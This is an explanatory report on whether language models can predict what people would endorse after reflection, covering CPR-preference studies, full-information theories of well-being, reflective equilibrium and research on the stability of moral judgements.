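# Predicting What People Would Endorse on Reflection, and Combining the Predictions

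## What is a reflective preference, and why predict one?

A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after a specified procedure of learning, reasoning or discussion. An expressed preference is what the person says or chooses now, without special information or deliberation. Economists, philosophers and doctors have used versions of this distinction for decades, because a choice based on a factual mistake is a poor guide to what the chooser wants. Researchers already use large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict how people will answer surveys. If a model could also predict what people would conclude after learning more and thinking longer, its predictions might substitute for asking them when that is impossible or too slow.

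### One patient, three answers

Suppose a doctor asks a 77-year-old woman whether she would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart stopped during an acute illness. She says yes. The doctor then explains that only 10 to 17 percent of patients in that position live to leave the hospital, and she changes her answer to no. Suppose also that before the conversation, a model given her medical history and some old survey answers had predicted that she would say yes once she knew the odds.

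E is her expressed answer, R(p) is her answer after a reflection procedure p, and P is the prediction. Here E is yes, p is the doctor's explanation, R(p) is no, and P is yes. The prediction is wrong as an estimate of R(p), but it would have been right as an estimate of E. Either can be the target of a prediction, so a model's accuracy figure means little until readers know which one the researchers scored it against.

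The patient is invented, but the odds and the change of mind are real. In *The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (1994), researchers interviewed 287 patients aged 60 or over at a geriatrics practice in Denver. Before hearing the odds of survival, 41 percent wanted CPR during an acute illness; afterwards, 22 percent did. For a chronic illness with less than a year to live, the share fell from 11 to 5 percent. Some patients may have taken the discouraging numbers as a hint from the interviewer, but the study did ask the same people the same question before and after giving them information about survival.

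Many people still answer the question without that information. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* uses a 2019 to 2020 Swiss survey of 1,469 adults aged 58 and over. About 65 percent wanted to be resuscitated, but only 9.3 percent knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital has at most a one-in-four chance of surviving CPR and being discharged. Respondents who knew this were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. This correlation may not be causal, since people who dislike the idea of CPR may be more likely to read about it.

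### Revealed, informed and reflective preferences

Economists often infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, define revealed preferences as the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions, and contrast them with normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. After six months, between 25 and 43 percent of new employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 percent when the company enrolled them unless they objected. The employees' taste for saving is unlikely to have changed that much, so inertia must have strongly influenced at least one of the two revealed preferences.

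A single person's choices can also conflict. Suppose an investment lowers well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, and the investor gives half weight to anything that does not happen immediately. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so the investment is worth −½·4 + ½·6 = 1, and she plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss is immediate but the gain is not, so the investment is worth −4 + ½·6 = −1, and she backs out. Her behaviour supports two opposite revealed preferences and does not settle which is hers. Beshears and colleagues list such choices over time as one warning sign, along with passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience and marketing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people meet in real life, which excludes many of the questions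 one would most like to ask a model.

An older answer is to correct the mistakes. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi defined a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is a man with pneumonia who asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. The man's informed preference is for drug A, the better treatment, even though he actually prefers B. Harsanyi acknowledged that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

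In the notation above, Harsanyi's informed preference is R(p) for an ideal p that no one can carry out. The Denver interviews used a p that takes a few minutes. The ideal p has more moral authority, but a researcher can run the short one and check a prediction against the result.

A reflective preference can also differ from what is good for the person, because someone can think hard and still endorse a choice that harms her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) uses two terms from political theory: a delegate votes as the people she represents would vote, and a trustee votes for what she judges to be in their interest. When Fulay and colleagues had language models estimate the long-term interests of simulated voters, the resulting votes on contested policies moved towards the positions the models gave with no voter in the prompt. Predicting R(p) fits neither role, because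 it means estimating what the person would say after p, whether or not that serves her interests.

### Why the procedure has to be named

R is undefined until someone specifies p. Becker, Lecheler and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*, reviewed 15 randomised trials of ways to talk with patients about CPR. In one trial, patients with advanced cancer were randomly assigned either to hear a verbal description or to watch a three-minute video that included a simulated resuscitation and a real patient on a ventilator. In the verbal group, 38 of 80 patients (48 percent) wanted CPR, compared with 14 of 70 (20 percent) in the video group. Both groups had information about the treatment, so the share of patients who want CPR once informed depends on the procedure used to inform them.

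The details of p do not always matter this much. In a trial with older hospital patients, 39 of 50 wanted CPR after a script alone, and the same number did after the script and a video. But Becker and colleagues pooled 11 trials with 1,463 patients and found that, overall, the interventions raised the share who declined resuscitation.

Timing is also part of p. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change their users' preferences, scores a course of events τ by D(τ; θ_T), where θ_T is the person's preferences at time T. D is high if, judging by those preferences, she would rather have had some available alternative. The same events can therefore get different scores at different times T. The definition doesn't specify how to elicit D or which parts of τ count as open to revision, so a researcher has to decide both before computing a score.

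Some procedures are specified in some detail. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes a medical choice, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review of 209 trials with 107,698 participants, found that the aids raised knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. It also found, with moderate certainty, that they made people 1.75 times as likely to choose in line with their informed values. The best-known procedure for groups is the deliberative poll, which surveys a representative sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), its purpose is to reveal what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more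 deeply.

A person's considered view need not exist before they reflect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences as constructed by people from their values, norms and reasons, and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats reflection as the process in which many preferences form. R(p) can still denote the answer at the end of p, though on this view p helped form it.

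### How a language model answers as someone else

The cheapest method is to use a persona, a description of a person placed in the model's prompt before the question. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026), a persona consists of 13 attributes, including party, age, race, education, income and state, and the model must reply with a number from 0 to 10. Two people who share all 13 attributes get the same persona, so *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) classes this kind of model as one that represents a segment of the population.

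A digital twin is a model of one real, identified person, built from that person's own answers, interviews or writing. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe one project that prompted a model with a two-hour interview transcript of about 6,500 words for each of 1,052 Americans, and another that used more than 500 survey items per person. They built their own twins from an existing German household survey. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), short instructions direct the model to answer as a specific human would and to treat the record "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". Designers also have to choose how much of the record to include. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares four versions: 34 background variables alone, those variables with a written summary of past answers, and two versions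 that add relevant past answers to the summary, one selecting them by shared words and the other by similar meaning.

Unlike personas and twins, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by continuing its training on many recorded human responses until its outputs resemble them more closely. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembling a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. A fine-tuned model still needs a description of the person whose answer it predicts, so fine-tuning can be combined with personas or twins.

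All these methods draw mainly on expressed answers, and Fulay and colleagues point out that researchers usually score the results against expressed answers too. To predict R(p) with a persona or a twin, researchers can put the material from p, such as the survival odds or a policy briefing, into the prompt and then ask the question. A persona or twin that matches the person's initial answer may still not change its answer as the person would.

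### Where a prediction might be used

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia cannot say what treatment she wants, so a surrogate decides for her. Under the usual standard, substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Patient preference predictors are models meant to estimate that choice.

A charity or a city may face thousands of small decisions on which its members deserve a say, but they cannot vote on every one. In virtual democracy, a model of each member predicts how they would vote, and a voting rule combines the predictions.

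The designers of a powerful AI system have to give it aims, but people's present wishes may be ill-informed or short-sighted. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further, wherever their wishes would then agree.

Prediction is attractive in such cases partly because reflection takes a long time. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, an early project, estimated that one careful verdict on a politician's factual claim could take five hours of research. The team therefore collected many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and trained algorithms to predict the slow ones, using the quick ones as noisy evidence. In this report's notation, the quick judgements are E, the slow ones are R(p), and the team wanted P to match R(p).

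### Three gaps

A collective decision based on predictions can go wrong at three points between today's answers and the decision itself. One is the gap between E and R(p). In Denver, this gap was at least 19 of every 100 patients (41 minus 22). The true number may be higher, because any patient who moved from no to yes would cancel out one who moved from yes to no.

There is also a gap between R(p) and P. If a model predicted every Denver patient's first answer correctly, and we used those predictions as forecasts of the answers after the doctor's explanation, we would be right about at most 81 patients in 100. Predicting "no CPR" for everyone, with no model or individual data, would be right about 78. Using perfect knowledge of E this way therefore adds at most three percentage points of accuracy here. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns, based on personality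 questionnaires, that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual.

Putting p into the prompt does not reliably close this gap. Wali and Tayyab gave five models the briefing materials from an American deliberative poll. The human participants became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, and none of the five models matched the human change. The humans also took part in group discussions, but the models in the main test did not, so part of the mismatch may come from a difference in p.

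The last gap is between individual views and a collective verdict. Even if every prediction were right, the verdict could depend on how the views were combined. Suppose a hospital wanted a single default for heart-failure patients who arrive unable to speak. In a trial that Becker and colleagues reviewed, 123 heart-failure patients heard a description of three goals of care. Among them, 41 percent chose life-prolonging care, 30 percent chose comfort care and 22 percent chose limited medical care, while 8 percent were uncertain. If the most popular option wins, the default is life-prolonging care. But if everyone who chose limited care would prefer comfort care to life-prolonging care, comfort care wins a head-to-head vote by 52 percent to 41.

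## Is there a fact about what a person would endorse on reflection?

A prediction of R(p) can be right only if there is some answer the person would give after p. This is easy to accept for a short p, such as the Denver interviews, because a patient the researchers never met would presumably have given some answer too. But philosophers have mostly written about an ideal p like Harsanyi's, and nobody can check whether that would produce one answer, several or none. Even if it produced exactly one, the person could still ask why she should follow it.

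### What a better-informed self would want

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. Later philosophers extended this into full-information accounts, on which a person's good is whatever she would want if she knew what all the lives open to her would be like.

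Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at moments when they bear on her desires. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. Suppose a man wants to be a surgeon only because his father admired surgeons. If the wish would fade once he dwelt on the working hours and on where the wish came from, it isn't rational in Brandt's sense. Brandt required only available information, roughly what the science of the person's day could supply. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives.

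Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), involves two selves. As Shemmer summarizes it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), something is good for me exactly when my fully informed self, considering my actual situation, would want me to want it. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. It may not want them for itself, since it is only advising him. Shemmer adds the restriction that the informed self can reasonably want me to want only what it could reliably explain to me.

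Michael Smith used the same two selves in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to explain reasons for action. On his view, a person has reason to do what she would want her actual self to do if she were fully rational. Smith discussed a squash player who has just lost badly and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of the player would be calm and shake hands, but would want the angry player to leave the court. So a model that predicts what an ideal version of someone would do can be wrong about what that version would advise. Smith counted having coherent desires as part of being fully rational, and he thought that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

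### Can one mind compare every life?

Sobel defended idealisation in 2009, but fifteen years earlier Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had called the full-information approach unworkable. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, her informed self must know what each would be like to live.
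2. For some lives, only someone with the experiences and character that go with that life can know this.
3. Nobody can have all of those experiences and characters at once.
4. So no informed self can rank all the lives.

Sobel supports the third premise with the example of a first kiss. Someone who has sampled many possible first kisses can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati uses the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that nobody with a stable personality would be left to prefer one life to the other.

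Sobel considered two ways around the problem. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel's argument, calls them the serial and amnesia models. In the serial model, the informed self lives the lives one after another, so it brings knowledge to the later lives that the actual person would lack. In the amnesia model, it forgets each life before starting the next. Its verdicts from different lives may then conflict, and there has to be some way to settle them.

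Each premise has critics. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis that Gwern summarises, denies the second because he thinks an advisor could assess a life from facts about it without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell has the advisor compare lives in pairs and use points to break ties. He argues that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as it is when people compare flavours of ice cream. The first premise is the easiest to give up. Norlin notes that Rosati's argument applies only if full information means everything there is to know, and that she might accept an account that required only everything the person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) likewise thinks that a less demanding information requirement might avoid the criticism.

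I find the argument convincing against an advisor who ranks every possible life, but most decisions don't require such a complete ranking. The patient deciding about CPR has only a few outcomes to compare. Still, one of them is surviving with severe brain damage, and she may be unable to know what that is like without becoming a very different person. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

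### The same facts, presented differently

Velleman (1988) also objected to Brandt that a person can learn the same fact from a statistic, a story or a film, and each may leave her with different desires. If so, a complete list of facts does not determine what she would want after learning them. Brandt's requirement that the presentation be vivid doesn't help much. Vivid pictures of dying on a ventilator and of a grandchild's wedding are both accurate, and they push a decision about CPR in opposite directions.

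In the cancer trial, far fewer patients wanted CPR after watching a video than after hearing a verbal description. This suggests that presentation may affect what patients want, but the trial doesn't isolate that effect, because patients probably also learned things from the video that the description left out.

One reply is to choose the presentation that gives the most accurate impression of what the option would be like. Sobel, following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, calls this a perfect forecast, both emotional and intellectual. This standard would rule out a film that made resuscitation look painless. But the dead have no experiences, so a forecast of experience covers only one of the patient's two options.

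Loeb also asked what to do if a person's idealised selves conflict. Suppose two versions of a woman learn the same facts by different routes, and one recommends life A while the other recommends life B. If her good is whatever her informed self would want, and both versions count as informed, the definition gives two incompatible answers. A commenter on Gwern's reconstruction replies that A and B may be incomparable. An account of well-being may not have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. This seems right to me, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that there is always a single correct answer to predict.

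### Why defer to the informed self?

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) would apply even if the informed self gave a single clear answer. As Sobel explains it, Enoch compares idealising to putting a fresh battery in a watch. We change the battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Defenders of full-information accounts think that informed desires make things good for a person, so on their view there is no independent fact for those desires to track. They therefore can't justify idealising the way we justify changing the battery. Enoch concluded that they have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones, unless they admit to revising the ordinary idea of value.

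Sobel answers with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has her cleanse her palate between samples, keeps her equally hungry for each and varies the order. These precautions ensure that her liking responds to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste, and they require no independent theory of which flavour she ought to like. Sobel argues that, in the same way, being informed makes a person's desire a desire for the option as it is, rather than as she falsely imagines it. Enoch has since replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

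Sobel's answer works well when reflection corrects a false picture of an option, as with Harsanyi's pneumonia patient. But people want reflection to do more than that. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) lists eight cases in which a person's present attitudes seem mistaken. Only one involves a straightforward factual error, in which a man wants his puppy to be happy but the puppy is an unconscious robot. In another, a woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. In a third, a woman wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. The first woman might still have circular preferences after a perfect forecast of life in each city, and the second might still have her unwanted desire after a perfect forecast of the colleague's suffering.

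Rosati also worries about whether an informed self's advice has authority for the actual person. In Norlin's account, a person who freely points out her friends' faults might need empathy to understand how this hurts them. Her informed self would have that empathy, but she doesn't, so she may not care what her informed self recommends. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals, including her ideas about what kind of person to be, are already part of what motivates her. This reply helps if she wishes she were more empathetic, but if she doesn't, a correct prediction of her informed self's advice could still fail to motivate her.

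### Reflective equilibrium

Another tradition describes how people might revise their views without a fully informed advisor. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a person who starts with her considered judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her judgements and principles fit together and she has no reason to change either.

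One of Carlsmith's cases shows how much freedom this leaves. Giovanni thinks that he may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two choices. These beliefs are inconsistent, so he has to give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which. Carlsmith's Giovanni would give up the third. Someone else might give up the second and donate much more to charity, and her views would be just as consistent.

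Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a computer model of the process in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). An agent accepts or rejects sentences from a fixed list, and a set of arguments determines which combinations are consistent. The model scores a set of commitments C together with a theory T:

Z = α₁·account(C, T) + α₂·systematicity(T) + α₃·faithfulness(C, C₀)

Account measures how well the theory covers the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles cover a lot. Faithfulness measures how well the new commitments preserve C₀, the ones the agent started with. The three weights, α₁ to α₃, set how much each measure counts toward the score. The program starts from C₀ and picks the theory with the highest score, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

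The starting point, C₀, matters for two reasons. It determines the first theory the program picks, and it also appears in the score, so two positions that tie on account and systematicity can rank differently for agents who began in different places. The program breaks exact ties at random, so even the same starting point may have several possible endpoints.

Andreas Freivogel ran simulations with this model in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023). The process increased agreement among the agents, but they did not all reach the same outcome. The simulated agents have short lists of sentences, and the results depend on how the model's designers define and weight the three measures. But the agents never forget an argument or get tired, so those human weaknesses can't explain why their outcomes differed.

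### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose a 60-year-old woman is deciding whether to refuse in advance any antibiotics for pneumonia if she one day has severe dementia but seems content. She starts out undecided and hears two arguments. Argument A is that she should refuse, because the values she has lived by should govern how her life ends. Argument B is that she should not, because the patient would be enjoying her days and would no longer hold those values.

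Let her leaning be a number, positive for refusing treatment and negative for accepting it. Either argument moves her by 2 if she is undecided or already agrees with it, but by only 1 if it opposes her current view, because she can already answer part of it.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second | Her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +2 | +2 − 1 = +1 | Refuse antibiotics |
| B, then A | −2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Accept antibiotics |

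Hearing the arguments again doesn't make the two versions of her agree. If A and B have the same force as before, the first woman moves to +3 and then back to +2, while the second moves to −3 and then back to −2. Both have heard every argument and had time to think, and each is now more confident than she was after the first round.

This is partly a bias that a better p would remove. If she held off judgement until she had heard both arguments, neither would have a head start. But her leaning would then be 2 − 2 = 0, so removing the effect of order in this example eliminates both answers and leaves her undecided.

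Discounting a contrary argument isn't always unreasonable either. Someone who has accepted A can reply to B that a few contented months do not outweigh the values of a lifetime. Someone who has accepted B can reply to A that those values belonged to a person who is no longer there to be hurt. In real life, the order of people's experiences can matter as well as the order of the arguments they hear. A woman who nurses a cheerful father through dementia before she thinks about living wills may respond differently to argument A than one who signs her living will first.

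"What she would conclude after hearing A and B" is therefore ambiguous. If p specifies the order, there is a fact about what she would conclude in each order. Otherwise, R(p) has two values.

### Choosing among the endpoints

Carlsmith asks whether anything could single out one endpoint as the person's true values, and his answer is mostly no. He starts with the fully informed self, which would be strange. Nothing like a human brain could hold all the facts, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light whose value he can't explain to the present Joe. He says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe has no obvious way of telling whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has become an alien.

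The person's own attitudes may not settle which procedure to use, because she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about what to value. She may also favour a bad procedure, such as one that locks in her present beliefs before she learns much. Carlsmith considers a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too knows what she would conclude after reading it, but she still has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it.

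She would have to specify what ideal reflection is before she could define the right procedure as the one she would choose after it. She could require that a procedure be approved by the person who comes out of it, but brainwashing can pass that test, since its victims may be grateful for it. Adding more checks leads to a regress. If ten copies of her thought for a thousand years, she could still wonder why the procedure didn't use a hundred copies or a billion years.

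Carlsmith thinks that many different procedures might still converge, and that even if they don't, few of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats. He can treat those as mistakes without knowing which idealised self is the right one. Where the selves disagree, he thinks a person has to choose which ones to listen to. He compares them to advisors, and he trusts them less as they become harder to understand. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every procedure leads to it.

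I think Carlsmith is right that a forecast can't make this choice for someone. But his argument is mainly about authority. There may still be a fact about what people would conclude after an ordinary conversation or a week of reading, and it may be predictable.

### The reasons behind a preference

Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of the content of people's values. Tan also made a broader version of the objection with Edelman and colleagues in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They pointed out that a ranking looks the same whether it reflects a value, an addiction, a fad or pressure from other people. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships may be ambitious, or she may be doing what everyone around her expects.

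Edelman and colleagues argue that idealising a preference, so that reflection filters out the addiction and the pressure, requires standards that preferences don't supply, such as what counts as full information and which conditions count as distorting. They also argue that a ranking can't include people's reasons. Suppose one group puts free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, and another puts moderation first because it protects human dignity. The two groups could argue and perhaps change their minds, but a record of their rankings would make the disagreement look like a difference in taste.

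The missing reasons matter for prediction. Suppose two patients decline CPR after hearing the odds, one because the odds are poor and the other because she feels that her life is complete. Their reflective preferences are identical, but if a new treatment raised survival to 60 percent, the first would probably change her mind and the second probably wouldn't. A model that had learned only their answers could not predict this difference.

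Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would represent what people care about in a structured form and distinguish values from passing wants. They say these models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their criticism is a good reason to record why people hold their views, but it doesn't require giving up R(p). A researcher can make stating reasons part of p and ask a model to predict the reasons along with the answer. The researcher still has to choose p by outside standards and defend those standards.

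### What a predictor can aim at

Sometimes a person would reach the same answer under any reasonable version of p. The predictor can then try to predict that answer, and researchers can score the predictor by how often it is right.

For other people, R(p) is a range, so a score based on single answers can mislead. Imagine 100 people facing the antibiotics question, who will hear the two arguments in random order. Fifty would refuse antibiotics in either order, 30 would accept them in either order, and 20 would side with whichever argument they heard first. A model given all this information about each person, but not the order, would predict the first 80 correctly and, on average, 10 of the other 20, for an accuracy of 90 percent. No model without information about the order could do better on average. The missing 10 points would come from the random order, not from a mistake about any person.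 Experiments are needed to find out how many real people's answers depend on the order.

In such cases, it is better to predict a probability for each answer and identify the features of p that affect the answer. For the 20 people above, the right forecast is 50 percent, with a note that the answer depends on the order. Even a forecast that leaves several answers open can be useful. If every plausible version of p leads a patient to either comfort care or limited treatment, a surrogate can rule out life-prolonging care without knowing which of the two she would choose. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition similarly relies on the points where extrapolated wishes agree.

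R can also be indeterminate because nothing settles which p should count. A model can predict the result of a particular p, such as an hour with a balanced briefing, but even a perfectly accurate prediction would not show that this p was the right one to use. Someone has to choose p, and where possible that should be the person whose views the model is predicting. She could name the information she would want, the people she would want to talk to and the kinds of persuasion she would distrust. If she is sure of her values, she might reasonably allow only small changes to them, since an open-ended procedure could lead her to give up something she now thinks worth protecting.

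## How much do people's judgements change when they reflect?

Some people give a different answer to the same question a week later, even if they have learned nothing new and barely thought about it. A study that asks a question, has people reflect and then asks again will count these switches along with the real changes of mind. To measure the gap between E and R(p), a researcher has to know how much answers change without p.

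### Subtracting the noise

In a hypothetical study, 200 people each say which of two patients should get a scarce kidney. A researcher picks half of them at random to read a balanced briefing and gives the other half, the control group, an unrelated text. A week later, 25 of the 100 people who read the briefing give a different answer, and so do 12 of the 100 in the control group, so the briefing explains about 13 of the 25 switches.

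Subtraction slightly understates the effect here, because noise can also hide a change of mind. Someone may find the briefing persuasive and still slip back to her old answer on the day. Let n be the share of people who switch without the briefing, and r the share whose underlying view the briefing reverses. If noise affects everyone equally, the share who switch after the briefing is

c = r(1 − n) + (1 − r)n, which gives r = (c − n) / (1 − 2n).

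With c = 0.25 and n = 0.12, r is 0.13/0.76, or about 17 percent. If n were 0.5, the answers would be random and this kind of experiment could not estimate r.

The researcher can't use a value of n from an earlier study, because n varies a lot between questions. A control group also reflects the effects of anything else that happened during the week, such as a news story about transplants.

Noise is less of a problem for totals, because random switches in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Noise would explain little of the drop in the share of Denver patients who wanted CPR. But a model that predicts individuals still has to predict each person's switch correctly, including the switches that cancel out in the total.

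### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Psychologists often study moral judgement with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and co-authors had 122 adults judge such dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants' average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers considered highly consistent. But a correlation of averages doesn't measure how many people changed sides on a given dilemma.

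In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked 288 people, mostly in the UK, to rate six moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and then to rate them again six to eight days later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.72). On average, 49 percent of people changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14 percent moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share who changed sides ranged from 8 percent (interval 5 to 11) on the most stable dilemma to 20 percent (16 to 26) on the least stable. More than half the participants changed sides at least once.

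Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for another session to find out whether these people had thought about the dilemmas during the week, and 241 people gave usable answers. A change of mind that rests on a good reason should usually last. But people who had changed sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of changing sides on it in this session as everyone else. This doesn't rule out reflection, since someone who is torn may go back and forth as she thinks.

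The participants' own reports are more informative. About 16 percent said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind on at least one. These people accounted for 19 percent (interval 14 to 25) of the changes of side between the first two sessions, little more than their share of the sample. Scores on tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and cognitive reflection predicted changes of side weakly or not at all. So for these dilemmas, n is about one in seven, and little of it seems to come from reflection.

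In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that answers to dilemmas and to two standard questionnaires about moral values were similarly stable on three different measures. So the dilemmas' deliberate difficulty may not be why people's answers to them changed.

### The same two kidney patients, again and again

Two sessions aren't enough to tell whether someone changed her mind once or wavers all the time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients, including six pairs that appeared every time with the layout shuffled. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

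One hard pair in the larger study compared a patient who would gain five more years of life and had one more elderly dependant with a patient who had waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours a week, but was overweight. Participants gave their own usual answer to this pair 85.8 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points between people. The averages for the other two hard pairs were 86.4 and 87.9 percent. On three easy pairs, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, the averages were at least 99 percent. Only 5 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

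A 14 percent rate of unusual answers is different from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14 percent, which is the share of people who changed sides. Someone who departs from her usual answer a fraction d of the time will, if asked twice, give two different answers about 2d(1 − d) of the time. Averaging this over people, using the mean and standard deviation for the pair described above, implies that about 20 percent would switch on that pair if a researcher asked everyone twice and did nothing in between.

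Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On all three hard pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. The largest difference was 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as waiting time. People changed their answers most when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. Someone in that position has only a slight preference, so either a weak argument or her mood could probably change her answer.

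Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Fewer than a third of the people who started did so, and they may have been unusually careful. They answered inconsistently 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random.

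Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow a person's legitimate changes of view and ignore noise, but it is often impossible to tell the two apart from choices alone. Someone who starts relying on fewer features may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be bored and taking a shortcut.

Asking people for their reasons can prompt them to reflect. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependants should count when the interviewer asked why. Another, while comparing two patients, began to treat working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. For these people, answering the question was already a short reflection procedure. A control group that answers twice may also reflect a little, so subtracting its switches gives the effect of p beyond that of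 the question itself.

### When people break their own rules

Another approach is to show people that two of their judgements conflict and let them revise either, much as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in an experiment with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between lotteries for real money.

Participants first saw a set of general rules and decided, for each one, whether to let it make a choice for them. One rule was that if you pick an option from a set of three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Participants then made their own choices in 33 lottery questions, and some broke rules they had accepted. For example, someone might pick a 20 percent chance of $10 over both a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 option when the $7 option is removed. The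 experimenters then showed these participants the rule and their choices side by side, and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each of the six standard rules. Only about 10 percent accepted the opposite rules, so most people weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47 percent of the time, dropped the rule and kept their choices 13 percent of the time, and left the conflict in place 37 percent of the time.

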